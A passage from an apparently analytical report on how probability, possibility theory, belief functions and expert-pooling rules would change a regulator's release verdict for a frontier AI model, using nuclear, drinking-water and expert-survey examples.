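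The extra caution can protect against a kind of error that ordinary probabilities allow. Martin (2025), in *Possibilistic inferential models*, reviews the false confidence theorem, which Balch and colleagues proved in 2019. According to the theorem, for every method that turns data into a probability distribution for a continuous unknown, there are false hypotheses to which the method will often assign a high probability. In one of Martin's examples, a statistician fits a straight line to 25 points to find where the line crosses zero. The true crossing is at −3, but across 1,000 simulated data sets, a standard Bayesian analysis very often gave a high probability to the claim that the crossing was above −1.

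Martin's method builds a possibility distribution whose cuts (the sets of values with at least a given grade) are confidence regions. If a hypothesis is false, the method gives it a necessity above 0.95 in at most 5% of repeated data sets. A regulator would value that guarantee when the hypothesis is "this model is within the limit". But the guarantee depends on a statistical model of how the data arise. Repeated tests of an AI system may supply one, whereas an expert who is "90% sure" of a range for p offers no such guarantee.

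### Ranking without odds

Supporters of possibility theory argue that experts using it need to state only what they know. An expert may be sure that a large cyberattack would be less surprising than a loss of control, but unable to give odds for either. A ranking would have required less of the specialists in SaferAI's ransomware study, though it couldn't have produced an expected loss in dollars.

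The wording of the question may also affect which outcomes people consider. Derbyshire describes a randomised trial in which participants gave less extreme values for the factors behind a scenario when asked for "extreme, yet still probable" values than when asked for surprising ones. Asking for surprising values could help a regulator looking for neglected routes to harm. As Derbyshire acknowledges, the trial did not directly test Shackle's theory, and more extreme answers aren't necessarily more accurate.

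The calculations are also simple, since a list of 20 outcomes needs only 20 grades. *Divide-and-conquer with finite sample sizes* (2025) describes possibility theory as probability theory "with integration replaced by optimization". For a short list of scenarios, that means finding the highest grade. Statistical applications are harder, and Martin describes computing his distributions as nontrivial.

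### Forecasts of winter ozone

Lawson (2024), in *Communicating Risk with Possibility, Not Probability*, proposes using possibility theory to communicate weather risks. He argues that forecasters can recognise a rare event as possible before they can estimate its probability, so a forecast of possibility could give cautious users an earlier warning. The event's necessity would then measure how far the forecast excludes the alternatives.

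Lawson's example is winter ozone pollution in Utah's Uinta Basin, where calm air over deep snow traps emissions from the oil and gas industry. A computer applies rules such as "if the wind is calm and the snow is deep, then ozone is elevated". In one case, a wind of 1.6 metres per second counts as calm to degree 0.77, and 9.3 centimetres of snow counts as deep to degree 0.38. The possibility of elevated ozone is the lower of these two degrees, 0.38, which he describes as "somewhat possible".

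Sometimes no outcome reaches a grade of 1, although the theory requires one to. Lawson can then divide all the grades by the highest, or add an "unsure" category for the shortfall. Division can change a forecast considerably. If the highest grade were 0.38, dividing by it would turn "somewhat possible" into "fully possible". Lawson warns that the more a forecaster has to stretch the grades, the less physical meaning they keep. The "unsure" category seems safer because it shows that the evidence is weak.

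Lawson supports the proposal only with worked illustrations based on a simplified version of an ozone forecasting system. He did not test whether users understood the forecasts or made better decisions with them. He says the theory needs more accessible language and that a method for evaluating such forecasts has yet to be developed. Evaluation is a serious difficulty because a forecaster could give every event a possibility of 1 and a necessity of 0, and no outcome would contradict those forecasts.

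### A hundred small risks

Taking a maximum ignores the way small risks add up. Suppose there are 100 routes to a catastrophe, of which at most one can occur in a year, and each has a probability of 0.0001. The probability of a catastrophe is

100 × 0.0001 = 0.01

This is ten times θ, so the regulator should withhold the AI model. An assessor who gave each route a possibility of 0.0001 would also give a catastrophe a possibility of 0.0001, a tenth of θ, and would approve the model. The same mistake would hide the "risk creep" described earlier.

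Those grades are wrong on the numerical reading. Dubois and colleagues require every event's possibility to be at least as high as its probability, including the event that at least one of the 100 routes occurs. Some route must therefore have a possibility of 0.01 or more. If the assessor treats the routes alike, each gets 0.01, and the regulator correctly withholds the model.

This reply avoids a contradiction in the theory, but it has two drawbacks. Each route now has a possibility a hundred times its probability, which would mislead anyone who looked at that route alone. The assessor also had to add up the probabilities before choosing the grades. If 100 specialists each graded one route without knowing about the others, the maximum rule would not reveal the problem.

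Chains of reasoning have a similar weakness, because possibilistic logic makes a conclusion as certain as its least certain premise. If a company's argument that its model is safe rests on ten premises, each with a necessity of 0.9, the conclusion also has a necessity of 0.9. If the premises were independent and each had a probability of 0.9, the probability that all ten were true would be about 0.35. If nobody knew how they were related, it could be as low as 0. Grades chosen for each premise separately can therefore make a long safety argument look much stronger than it is.

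Dubois and Prade acknowledge that the basic logic treats an argument with several weak premises the same as one with a single weak premise. They address this by keeping the full list of grades and comparing the lists in order, as a dictionary orders words. An argument with two weak premises then ranks below an argument with one. If a regulator ranked AI models this way by their routes to harm, a model with 100 "barely possible" routes would rank as more dangerous than a model with one. But a single "quite possible" route would still outweigh any number of "barely possible" ones. A regulator can't use an ordinal scale to work out when many small risks amount to a large one, so it is a poor basis for limiting total risk.

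### What a grade of 0.4 means

Critics also ask what distinguishes a possibility of 0.4 from one of 0.5. Dubois and colleagues concede that numerical possibility theory had lacked the clear operational definitions that betting gives to probability. They offer two definitions, one based on bets and the other on observed frequencies.

In the first case, an expert's betting rates reveal only part of what the expert believes. The assessor therefore chooses the least committed belief function that would produce those rates, which is always a possibility distribution. In the second case, the probabilities come from plentiful data, and the assessor chooses the most informative possibility distribution that covers them.

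The two definitions can give quite different grades. Suppose that, if a catastrophe occurs, its possible causes have the following probabilities (again invented).

| Cause | Probability | Possibility, from bets | Possibility, from frequencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Biological attack | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Loss of control | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 |

To find a grade from bets, the assessor pairs the cause with each cause on the list, including itself, and adds the smaller probability from each pair. For a biological attack this gives 0.3 + 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.8. To find a grade from frequencies, the assessor adds the cause's probability to those of all less likely causes, which gives 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5.

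So the grades need not be arbitrary, but a regulator would have to choose a definition before setting a limit on them. Both definitions also start from probabilities, which experts with little evidence struggle to provide. The ordinal reading avoids this problem, but it only ranks outcomes and doesn't give them meaningful numerical values.

Careless grades can also break the theory's own rules. Bychkova, Bychkov and Lytvynchuk (2025), in *Resolving Zadeh's Paradox*, recommend possibility theory as a foundation for reliable AI. In their medical example, a brain tumour has a possibility and a necessity of 0.01 each. These grades are inconsistent, because any diagnosis with a necessity above zero must have a possibility of 1. A regulator could catch such errors automatically, but would find it much harder to detect a grade that is consistent but badly chosen.

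### Vague words and uncertain facts

Zadeh arrived at possibility theory through fuzzy sets, which has left some confusion between vagueness and uncertainty. If we know that Mary is 30, "Mary is young" may be true to degree 0.5, because 30 is a borderline age. This is a degree of truth, since we aren't uncertain about her age. If someone knows only that Mary is young, the possibility that she is 30 may also be 0.5, but here the number describes their uncertainty about her age. Dubois and Prade explain that the two numbers are equal only if the person knew nothing about Mary's age beforehand.

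Lawson's forecast mixes how well a word fits with uncertainty about an event. The snow is 9.3 centimetres deep, and 0.38 measures how well the word "deep" fits that depth. After applying the rule, the forecast uses the same 0.38 to express uncertainty about ozone. The rule may still be useful, but how well a word fits the snow is not in itself evidence about how likely pollution is.

A capability threshold can cause the same confusion. Suppose a company must withhold any model that gives "serious" help to novices trying to make a weapon, and in a trial a model raises their success rate from 10% to 18%. Further trials could reduce the uncertainty about whether this result would hold outside the laboratory, but the regulator would still have to define "serious" to settle whether an increase of eight percentage points qualifies. The running example largely avoids this problem because it defines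 the harm as an event that kills more than 50 people.

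## Whether the choice of framework changes a regulator's verdict

In the running example with crude evidence, the regulator withheld the model under one prior and released it under two others, while the interval alone gave no verdict. The numbers are invented, so the example shows only that the choice of framework can matter. Nuclear engineers and environmental scientists have occasionally analysed the same case with more than one framework and compared the results with a realistic limit.

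### A failed pump at EDF

Électricité de France (EDF), the French power utility, screens incidents at its nuclear plants for accident precursors, meaning events that brought a reactor noticeably closer to core damage. For each incident, engineers calculate

increase in risk = (t ÷ T) × (risk with the component failed − normal risk)

where t is the time the component was out of action and T is the time the plant spends in that operating state each year. The event counts as a precursor if the increase exceeds 1 in a million.

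*Representation of parameter uncertainty with evidence theory in Probabilistic Risk Assessment* (Le Duy, Vasseur and colleagues, 2010) applied this test to a turbine-driven pump in a backup water system. The pump was unavailable for 72 of the 236 hours a year that the plant spent in normal shutdown. To keep the calculation simple, the paper followed one accident sequence, which starts with the loss of an electrical switchboard. Of its 30 inputs, such as failure rates and the frequency of the initial fault, 28 were uncertain. With every input at its best estimate, the increase was about 0.2 in a million, so the event was not a precursor.

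EDF's data books give a best estimate and an error factor for each input. Dividing and multiplying the estimate by the error factor gives the lower and upper ends of a 90% range. Analysts usually turn these figures into a lognormal distribution, which is a bell curve on a logarithmic scale and has a long upper tail. They first have to decide whether the best estimate is the distribution's mean or its median. An early American nuclear database presented its best estimates as medians, but a later one recommended reading them as means.

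The long tail puts the mean above the median:

mean = median × exp(σ²/2), with σ = ln(error factor) ÷ 1.645

The mean is 1.25 times the median for an error factor of 3, 2.2 times for an error factor of 8, and 8.5 times for an error factor of 30. An analyst who reads the estimate as a mean rather than a median therefore shifts the whole distribution downwards, and the shift is largest for the most uncertain inputs.

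Le Duy and colleagues ran 50,000 simulations for each reading and then repeated the analysis with belief functions. The table gives the increase in risk in millionths, so the limit of one in a million appears as 1.

| Increase in risk | Estimates read as means | Estimates read as medians | Belief functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of exceeding the limit | 3.8% | 19.9% | 0 to 27.8% |
| Mean | 0.22 | 1.06 | 0.18 to 1.51 |
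| Median | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.11 to 0.41 |
| 95th percentile | 0.82 | 4.0 | 0.56 to 12.9 |

Nuclear analysts have traditionally wanted to be 95% sure that a system meets its limit. By that standard, EDF would dismiss the event in the first column and count it as a precursor in the second. Both columns use ordinary probability, so the change in verdict doesn't come from a change of framework. Only a rule based on the median would give the same verdict in all three columns.

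A simpler example in the same study shows how assuming a lognormal distribution can hide uncertainty. A system fails only if two identical valves both fail, and the limit is again 1 in a million. If the estimated mean failure probability of each valve is 0.000258 or less, the system's 95th percentile stays within the limit whatever the error factor, so the system passes even if the assessor admits to knowing almost nothing about the valves. This happens because a larger error factor lengthens the tail but also lowers the median, so the 95th percentile of a lognormal can never be more than about 3.9 times its mean.

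To construct the belief functions, Le Duy and colleagues gave each input a range from the estimate divided by the error factor to the estimate multiplied by it. They built one mass function that fixes only the mean within this range and another that puts half the mass on each side of the estimate, then mixed the two as if two experts had disagreed. For each combination of focal sets, they used a computer to search for the lowest and highest possible increase in risk. The result is wide because it allows for distributions of many shapes, including ones whose mass is at the top of each focal set.

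But 27.8% is not a true upper limit, because the ranges cover only 90% of the original distributions, and Le Duy and colleagues acknowledge that they neglect the rest. If the 28 inputs were independent, the chance that all of them fell inside their ranges would be 0.9^28, or about 5%. A more faithful mass function would leave 10% of the mass on each input uncommitted, which would widen the results further.

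Treating the two readings as if they came from disagreeing experts is also odd. The whole gap between 3.8% and 19.9% comes from not knowing what a number in a data book means. The people who compiled the book could probably explain it, and asking them would be more direct than using belief functions.

The range also doesn't settle what EDF should do, because a 5% limit on the chance of exceeding the threshold lies inside it. Le Duy and colleagues say that decision-makers can safely use such results, but concede that unfamiliar intervals make the decision harder. EDF does learn that the reassuring 3.8% depends on an assumption nobody had justified.

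### Contaminated drinking water

Dubois and Guyonnet give an example in which the inputs differ in quality. People drink water containing 1,1,2-trichloroethane, a solvent that may cause cancer, and the health authority tolerates at most one extra cancer per 100,000 people exposed. The case is hypothetical, but the formula comes from the US Environmental Protection Agency:

dose = (litres per day × concentration × days per year × years) ÷ (body weight × averaging time)

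excess risk = dose × cancer risk per unit of dose

Dubois and Guyonnet fix body weight at 70 kilograms and the averaging time at 70 years. They assume good data for two of the other five inputs and describe those with probability distributions. They use possibility distributions for the remaining three. All five distributions are triangular, with a peak between the lowest and highest values.

| Input | Form | Lowest | Peak | Highest |
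|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concentration (micrograms per litre) | Probability | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Years of exposure | Probability | 10 | 30 | 50 |
| Litres drunk per day | Possibility | 1 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| Days of exposure per year | Possibility | 200 | 250 | 350 |
| Cancer risk per unit of dose | Possibility | 0.02 | 0.057 | 0.1 |

The method, hybrid simulation, combines random sampling with interval arithmetic. A computer draws a concentration and a number of years at random. It then picks a grade of possibility and, for each of the other three inputs, takes the interval of values with at least that grade. It calculates the lowest and highest excess risk from the random values and the intervals, repeats the calculation for other grades, and then starts again with a new random draw.

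For instance, let the computer draw 12 micrograms per litre and 35 years. The excess risk per 100,000 people is then as follows.

| Grade of possibility | Lowest risk | Highest risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 1.1 |
| Just above 0 | 0.09 | 2.1 |

At grade 1, the risk is within the limit of 1. At the lower grades, the risk interval runs from below the limit to above it, so this draw only partly supports compliance.

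Dubois and Guyonnet used 100 draws and ten grades, and each resulting interval counts as a focal set with the same mass. *Joint propagation and exploitation of probabilistic and possibilistic information in risk assessment* (Baudrit, Dubois and Guyonnet, 2006) proposed a summary based on belief functions because earlier summaries confused variability with imprecision and so produced overly conservative results.

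The belief that the risk is within the limit was 62% and the plausibility was 100%. When Dubois and Guyonnet instead treated all five triangles as independent probability distributions, an ordinary simulation put the chance of compliance at 95%. An authority that wants to be 60% sure would accept the water under either method, but one that wants to be 90% sure would accept it on the ordinary simulation and find the hybrid result inconclusive. The choice of framework affects the verdict only when the required confidence lies between the belief and the plausibility.

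The hybrid result is wider mainly because its intervals, like the crude range, allow all the poorly known inputs to take their worst values together. An ordinary simulation draws them separately, and the more inputs an analyst treats this way, the narrower its result becomes. Pairing heavy drinkers of water with the highest estimate of toxicity can be reasonable even though the two are unrelated, because the solvent's toxicity is a single unknown number that doesn't vary at random from person to person. If it is near the top of its range, it is near the top for everyone. The ordinary simulation's result doesn't show this, because a 5% chance of exceeding the limit could mean that one person in twenty is over it, or that there is one chance in twenty that nearly everyone is.

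If the range is too wide, Dubois and Guyonnet would first collect more measurements. If that is impossible, they would use a pessimism weight to reduce the range to a single number.

### Ranges are not always stricter

The non-additive method made approval harder in both cases, but it doesn't always. *Some considerations on the treatment of uncertainties in risk assessment* (Aven and Zio, 2010) reports a comparison for the standby liquid control system of a boiling-water reactor. The analysts knew the failure rates of the components only roughly. They calculated the probability that this safety system would fail on demand with probability distributions alone, with possibility distributions alone, and with the hybrid method.

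| Method | Value that the failure probability stays below with at least 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| Probability | 0.060 |
| Possibility | 0.073 |
| Hybrid | 0.048 |

If a regulator set the limit at 0.05 (an invented figure), the system would pass only under the hybrid method, probably because a triangular possibility distribution has a fixed maximum, whereas a lognormal distribution has no upper bound. If so, the system would pass because of where the analysts set that maximum. A regulator who accepts ranges as the more cautious option therefore still has to check how the analysts chose the endpoints of those ranges.

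### The dispute in *Risk Analysis*

In 2010, the journal *Risk Analysis* published an exchange about whether intervals help decision-makers. The risk researcher Terje Aven opened it with *On the Need for Restricting the Probabilistic Analysis in Risk Assessments* (Aven, 2010), arguing that critics of subjective probability assume a risk assessment should report the true risk objectively. He argued that if its purpose is instead to describe what the analysts think about unknown quantities, intervals often fail to give decision-makers the support they need.

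In the reactor example, the hybrid method gives a probability of between 0.214 and 0.608 that the system's failure probability is 0.01 or less. A manager given this interval may reasonably ask which end the analysts find more credible. The analysts know the system better than the manager does, and Aven thinks they owe their employer a judgement.

Dubois (2010), in *Representation, Propagation, and Decision Issues in Risk Analysis Under Incomplete Probabilistic Information*, replied that analysts don't have to choose between bare intervals and exact probabilities. Belief functions and possibility distributions can express both an expert's opinion and how imprecise it is. He denied that such an analysis is purely objective, and recommended combining it with a full probabilistic one. Dubois and Guyonnet later added that two experts may well give different bounds, and that these bounds need not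 conflict.

Dubois also objected that a single distribution doesn't show how much further research could reduce the spread in a result. Aven and Zio give the Bayesian reply from the coin example, which is to put a distribution on the unknown frequency, but this works only where such a frequency exists.

In *Probability Theory and Consistent Reasoning* (North, 2010), the decision analyst Warner North defended ordinary probability and called interval analysis "a step in the wrong direction", in a passage that Aven and Zio quote. He thought the alternatives were harder to understand, and logically inconsistent unless they were equivalent to probability theory. The claim of inconsistency seems too strong, because coherent lower probabilities protect an assessor from a sure loss. His objection that the alternatives are hard to understand is more serious. Even Aven and Zio, who want to go beyond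 subjective probability, expect decision-makers to reject most applications of the alternatives as confusing, and they advise analysts to leave out the technical vocabulary.

Aven and Zio also cite the statisticians José Bernardo and Adrian Smith, who compare probabilities to measurements. Someone whose instrument shows only that a length is between 3.126 and 3.135 will record it as 3.13 and work with that. This is sensible when any value in the range would lead to the same action, but not for the crude range in the running example, which contains the threshold.

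Much of the disagreement depends on who makes the decision. In *Concerns, challenges and directions of development for the issue of representing uncertainty*, Flage, Aven and colleagues (2014) accept that exact probabilities may be enough when the assessor is also the decision-maker. But usually one group assesses the risk and another acts on it, and the second group can't tell from a probability how much knowledge supports it. The paper recommends that analysts still give exact probabilities when knowledge is poor, but also describe the evidence and assumptions behind them. It recommends adding intervals where the evidence comes in a form that supports them.

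This compromise suits a manager who trusts the analysts. Frontier AI companies, however, produce many of the risk estimates for their own models and have a motive to keep them low. A regulator relying on those estimates has more reason to ask for the range as well as the company's preferred figure, because the range shows how much that figure depends on assumptions. Someone must still eventually judge where in the range the truth is likely to lie, as Aven demands, but that need not be the company.

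### Probability still dominates

These arguments have not changed practice much. In *Methods for Uncertainty Representation in Risk Management*, Kutej and Rass (2026) screened about 370 candidate publications and sorted the methods into five families. They attribute the continued predominance of probabilistic methods to the methods' quantitative rigour, and note that technical standards and safety regulations have long relied on them. Belief functions, possibility theory and fuzzy logic form another family, which they consider better suited to incomplete knowledge but harder to calibrate and validate. They conclude that many fields have made only limited use of the available approaches in day-to-day risk management.

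The review has less on intervals and sets of probabilities. Kutej and Rass leave p-boxes and imprecise probability out of their main classification because, in their view, these fit only partly with the methods organisations commonly use. Wide use is also weak evidence that a method suits rare catastrophes, because most risk managers deal with more ordinary problems.

The pump, drinking water and standby system cases show that a verdict can change with the framework. How often it does is unclear, because Kutej and Rass found few studies that apply several methods to the same problem and compare the resulting decisions.

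### What carries over to frontier AI

Best estimates of AI risks also need to be labelled. The experts in SaferAI's cyber risk study gave a best guess with a lowest and a highest plausible value, much like an entry in EDF's data books. The label matters more for AI risks because less is known about them than about pumps. To illustrate this with the running example, suppose an expert's best estimate of p is 0.0005, with an error factor of 10 (both numbers are invented).

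| Treatment of the estimate | Mean of p | Chance that p exceeds θ |
|---|---|---|
| Lognormal, estimate read as the mean | 0.0005 | 12% |
| Lognormal, estimate read as the median | 0.0013 | 31% |
| Belief function, estimate read as the median | 0.0003 to 0.0028 | 0 to 50% |

A regulator who compares the mean with θ = 0.001 would release the model in the first case, withhold it in the second, and have no answer in the third. With an error factor of 3, the mean would be at most about 0.0006 on either lognormal reading, so the choice between them would not affect the verdict. A regulator could prevent the first disagreement by requiring companies to state whether an estimate is a mean or a median.

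The nuclear example relies on data that frontier AI lacks. EDF's best estimates come from operating experience with real components, so even the disputed lognormal curves stay fairly close to recorded failures. Its engineers could also list the 31 combinations of failures that would lead to core damage once the pump had failed. Frontier AI has no record of catastrophes and no comparable list. By the criteria of Flage and colleagues, knowledge is weak if any one of four conditions holds: the assumptions are strong simplifications, the data are missing or unreliable, the experts disagree, or nobody understands the phenomena well. All four probably apply to AI catastrophes.

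Le Duy and colleagues distinguish uncertainty about input values from uncertainty about whether the model is right and complete. They deal mainly with input values, as does the drinking-water example. But in the running example, 97% of the highest mean came from the possibility that the analysis had missed something. The engineering cases therefore probably understate how much the choice of framework matters for AI.

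Treating p as an unknown frequency makes sense for pumps because there are many similar pumps. Aven and Zio think a terrorist attack has no meaningful frequency, since there is no population of similar situations to count. On that view, a regulator can still ask how strongly the evidence supports the claim that an attack will happen, but shouldn't treat p as a fixed quantity that better data would reveal.

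Hybrid simulation would suit AI better if more of the inputs had good data. Repeated attacks by testers might show, for example, that a model's safeguards fail 3% of the time. If that figure also held against real attackers, it would replace the earlier range of 0.01 to 0.1 for the second step of the running example. With the other two steps unchanged, p would lie between

0.01 × 0.03 × 0.001 = 0.0000003

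and

0.1 × 0.03 × 1 = 0.003

The range would still span a factor of 10,000 and contain θ. Nearly all of its width would come from the number of capable attackers and their chance of success, which tests of the safeguards cannot measure.

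## How to combine experts who disagree

Regulators have to rely on experts to estimate how many capable attackers there are and how often they would succeed, but experts on AI risk disagree widely. A regulator who consults several experts needs a rule for combining their estimates, and two reasonable rules can lead to opposite verdicts from the same estimates.

### How far the experts differ

The newest figures come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, which surveyed AI experts, superforecasters (people with a proven record of accurate forecasts) and the general public between 19 May and 10 June 2026. Respondents estimated how likely AI is to cause an event by the end of 2050 that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage. The median estimate was 62% among experts, 70% among superforecasters and 35% among the public. If the yearly risk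 were constant, 62% would mean about 4% a year, or forty times θ. But these estimates cover every AI system in the world and include events that only cost money, so they are not estimates of p for a single model.

The survey also asked about a catastrophe in which AI kills more than 10% of all people within five years. The median expert put the probability of this happening by 2030 at 0.08% if AI progress is slow and 1% if it is rapid.

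*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports much higher figures for the same horizon, from 272 experts consulted in late 2025. On average, the experts gave AI's "dangerous capabilities" a 21.5% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if nobody takes new measures against AI risks. Part of the gap comes from the definition of catastrophe, which required only a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. Saeri and colleagues note that forecasting tournaments with a threshold of about 800 million deaths produced estimates of 0.01% to 0.35%.

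Part of the gap may also come from comparing means from one study with medians from the other. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a 2023 survey in which 1,321 AI researchers gave the probability that AI causes human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of control over our future. Their median answer was 5%, but their mean was 16.2% because a minority gave very high figures.

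Groups of experts also disagree with each other. In a 2022 tournament, the median superforecaster put the probability of an AI-caused catastrophe by 2100 at 2.1%, while the median AI expert put it at 12%, according to Digital Watch's *Why are superforecasters more optimistic than experts on the AI apocalypse?* Individual estimates vary even more. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists public estimates of the probability of "doom" from AI that range from below 0.01% (Yann LeCun) to 99.9% (Roman Yampolskiy).

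θ limits yearly risk, which few surveys estimate. An exception is the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, with 46 experts and 22 superforecasters. The median expert put the yearly risk of a large human-caused epidemic at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% with AI. The difference, 0.012 a year, is twelve times θ, though again it covers all AI models together.

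### Disagreement about the question

Some of this disagreement would disappear if everyone answered the same question. *The AI Risk Spectrum* points out that "doom" can mean extinction, permanent disempowerment or some other existential catastrophe. Commenters on *Introducing LEAP*, the post announcing the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, objected that the report had presented the answers to one question as the probability of a scenario, when the question had asked what panelists would say about that scenario. The institute corrected the wording.

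Experts can also misread a clear question. In SaferAI's study of ransomware, one expert gave a figure that was a third of the baseline for a world without useful AI, apparently because the expert had ignored it. The experts in that study also disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities.

The Delphi method, which Saeri and colleagues used, can catch such mistakes. Experts answer anonymously, read each other's reasons and revise their answers over several rounds. Any disagreement that remains is more likely to be about the risk itself, and this is the disagreement a combination rule should address.

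### Averaging probabilities

The simplest rule is the linear pool, a weighted average of the experts' probabilities:

P(A) = w₁ × P₁(A) + w₂ × P₂(A)

The weights sum to 1. Saeri and colleagues averaged their experts' distributions this way, and SaferAI's method of picking an expert at random gives the same result as a linear pool with equal weights. EDF's mixture of two mass functions applies the same idea to belief functions.

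When a risk model has several steps, the result can depend on whether the analyst averages the experts' figures before or after multiplying the steps. Suppose a catastrophe requires two steps, and one expert gives each step a probability of 0.1 while another gives each 0.01. Multiplying each expert's figures first gives 0.01 and 0.0001, which average to about 0.005. Averaging each step first gives 0.055 × 0.055, or about 0.003. Murray and colleagues avoid this problem by drawing all the figures in each run of the model from a single expert, which keeps a pessimist's high figures together. They also warn that experts may imagine different attacks when they estimate a narrow step, so a mix of their figures may not describe any coherent attack.

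The logarithmic pool multiplies probabilities instead of adding them:

P(x) = P₁(x)^w₁ × P₂(x)^w₂ ÷ (the sum of such products over all outcomes)

With equal weights, the logarithmic pool is the geometric mean of the experts' probabilities, rescaled to sum to 1. One technical advantage over the linear pool is that when all the experts apply Bayes' rule to the same new evidence, the analyst gets the same answer by pooling before or after they update.

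For rare events, the two pools can produce very different probabilities. Suppose one expert puts p at 0.0001 and another at 0.005. The linear pool gives 0.00255, so the regulator must withhold the model. The logarithmic pool gives about 0.0007, so the company may release it. Both results are ordinary probabilities, and neither expert has reasoned incorrectly.

### Weights based on performance

Equal weights are hard to defend if some experts are much better than others. Roger Cooke's method, published in 1991, sets the weights by testing the experts. They answer questions from their field whose answers the analyst already knows, giving a best guess and a range for each. A calibration score measures how well the ranges match the truth, which should lie inside an expert's 90% ranges about nine times in ten. An information score is higher for narrower ranges. Each expert's weight is proportional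 to the product of the two scores, and is zero if the calibration is too poor. The analyst then uses the weights in a linear pool.

*Scalable Delphi* (2026) lists performance weighting among the standard practices in high-stakes fields. The choice of weights could decide whether a model passes. In the last example, the model passes if the more pessimistic expert's weight is below about 18%.

Nobody can test experts on past AI catastrophes, so it is hard to find test questions that are close enough to the real one. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored the 169 participants in the 2022 tournament on 38 questions that had been settled by mid-2025, and found that superforecasters and domain experts were about equally accurate overall. Weights based on those questions would therefore be similar for the two groups, and would do little to settle whether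 2.1% or 12% is the better estimate.

Questions about AI capabilities may better distinguish accurate forecasters from inaccurate ones. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites a 2025 survey in which a quarter of the experts gave AI an 81% chance by 2040 of solving a Millennium Prize Problem, one of a short list of famous mathematical problems. Another quarter gave it only 30%. Once the outcome is known, these forecasts can be scored, and the two groups would get quite different scores. But an expert who predicts AI's capabilities well may still misjudge how often people will use AI to cause harm.

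### Unions and intersections

When experts give intervals for p, we face a different choice. Suppose one expert says p lies between 0.00001 and 0.0005, and another says between 0.0002 and 0.005.

| Rule | Combined range | Position of θ = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| Intersection | 0.0002 to 0.0005 | above the range |
| Union | 0.00001 to 0.005 | inside the range |

The intersection keeps only the values that both experts allow, so it is correct if both are right. The union keeps every value that either expert allows, so it is correct if at least one is right. A regulator who takes the intersection would release the model, whereas the union does not settle whether to release it.

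If the experts' intervals don't overlap, their intersection is empty, which means at least one expert must be wrong. The union of separate intervals has a gap in the middle, and filling the gap to get a single range adds values that both experts excluded. Credal sets give a reason to fill it, because they must include every weighted average of their members. If two experts give the exact probabilities 0.0001 and 0.005, the range between them contains the linear pool for every choice of weights. A regulator who can't justify any particular weights can report that range instead of a single pooled probability.

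The union can't become narrower as more experts join. A panel that included LeCun and Yampolskiy would produce a nearly vacuous range, from below 0.0001 to 0.999, however many experts with moderate estimates the regulator added. Unions therefore suit small panels whose members have given careful bounds.

Possibility theory has corresponding rules. For each outcome, the minimum rule takes the lowest grade any expert gives, like an intersection, and the maximum rule takes the highest, like a union.

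### Dempster's rule and Zadeh's counterexample

Dempster's rule combines mass functions. The analyst takes every pair of focal sets, one from each expert, multiplies their masses and assigns the product to the outcomes the two sets have in common. Some pairs have no outcome in common, and the total of their products is the conflict, K. The analyst discards K and rescales the rest:

m(A) = (sum of m₁(E) × m₂(F) over all pairs whose overlap is A) ÷ (1 − K)

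Lotfi Zadeh criticized this last step in a 1984 review of Shafer's book, using an example about two doctors. He returned to the theory in *A Simple View of the Dempster-Shafer Theory of Evidence* (Zadeh, 1986). The doctors example is easy to adapt to AI. Suppose an optimist assigns a mass of 0.99 to a model causing negligible harm and 0.01 to moderate harm, while a pessimist assigns 0.99 to catastrophic harm and 0.01 to moderate harm. The products are as follows.

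| | Pessimist: moderate (0.01) | Pessimist: catastrophic (0.99) |
|---|---|---|
| **Optimist: negligible (0.99)** | conflict, 0.0099 | conflict, 0.9801 |
| **Optimist: moderate (0.01)** | moderate, 0.0001 | conflict, 0.0099 |

The conflict is 0.9999, and the only product left is 0.0001 for moderate harm. Dividing this 0.0001 by 1 − 0.9999 gives 1. In the combined result, moderate harm is certain and a catastrophe is ruled out, even though both experts thought moderate harm very unlikely.

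This result hardly depends on the exact numbers. *Adaptative combination rule and proportional conflict redistribution rule for information fusion* uses the same example with masses of 0.9 and 0.1, and Dempster's rule again assigns a mass of 1 to the outcome that both sources considered unlikely.

Logarithmic pooling has the same problem as belief functions. It multiplies the experts' probabilities, so a single zero makes the product zero. The optimist gave a catastrophe a probability of exactly 0, and the pessimist did the same for negligible harm, so the logarithmic pool also gives moderate harm a probability of 1. The linear pool gives 0.495 to negligible harm, 0.01 to moderate harm and 0.495 to a catastrophe.

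Defenders of Dempster's rule can reply that the answer follows from what the experts said. If both are completely reliable, the optimist has excluded a catastrophe and the pessimist has excluded negligible harm, so only moderate harm remains. *Conjunctive and Disjunctive Combination of Belief Functions* (Denœux, 2007) notes the argument that such problems often come from describing the situation incorrectly or incompletely. Here, the mistake would be treating two people who contradict each other as infallible. *DSmT*, which proposes a rival theory, objects that one defence of the rule, by Haenni, solves a modified version of the example rather than the original. But modifying the example seems reasonable, because no expert on frontier AI could justify a probability of exactly 0 for a catastrophe.

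### Discounting the experts

One way to modify the example is to discount each expert before combining them, which moves part of each expert's mass to ignorance. Denœux argues that most beliefs should have at least a little mass on ignorance, even beliefs about a coin toss, since no coin is perfectly balanced.

With a discount of 10%, the optimist's masses become 0.891 for negligible harm, 0.009 for moderate harm and 0.1 for ignorance. The pessimist's masses change in the same way. The product for catastrophic harm is now 0.891 × 0.1 = 0.0891, because the pessimist's mass on catastrophe is compatible with the optimist's ignorance. After rescaling, Dempster's rule gives about 0.47 each to negligible and catastrophic harm, 0.01 to moderate harm and 0.05 to ignorance.

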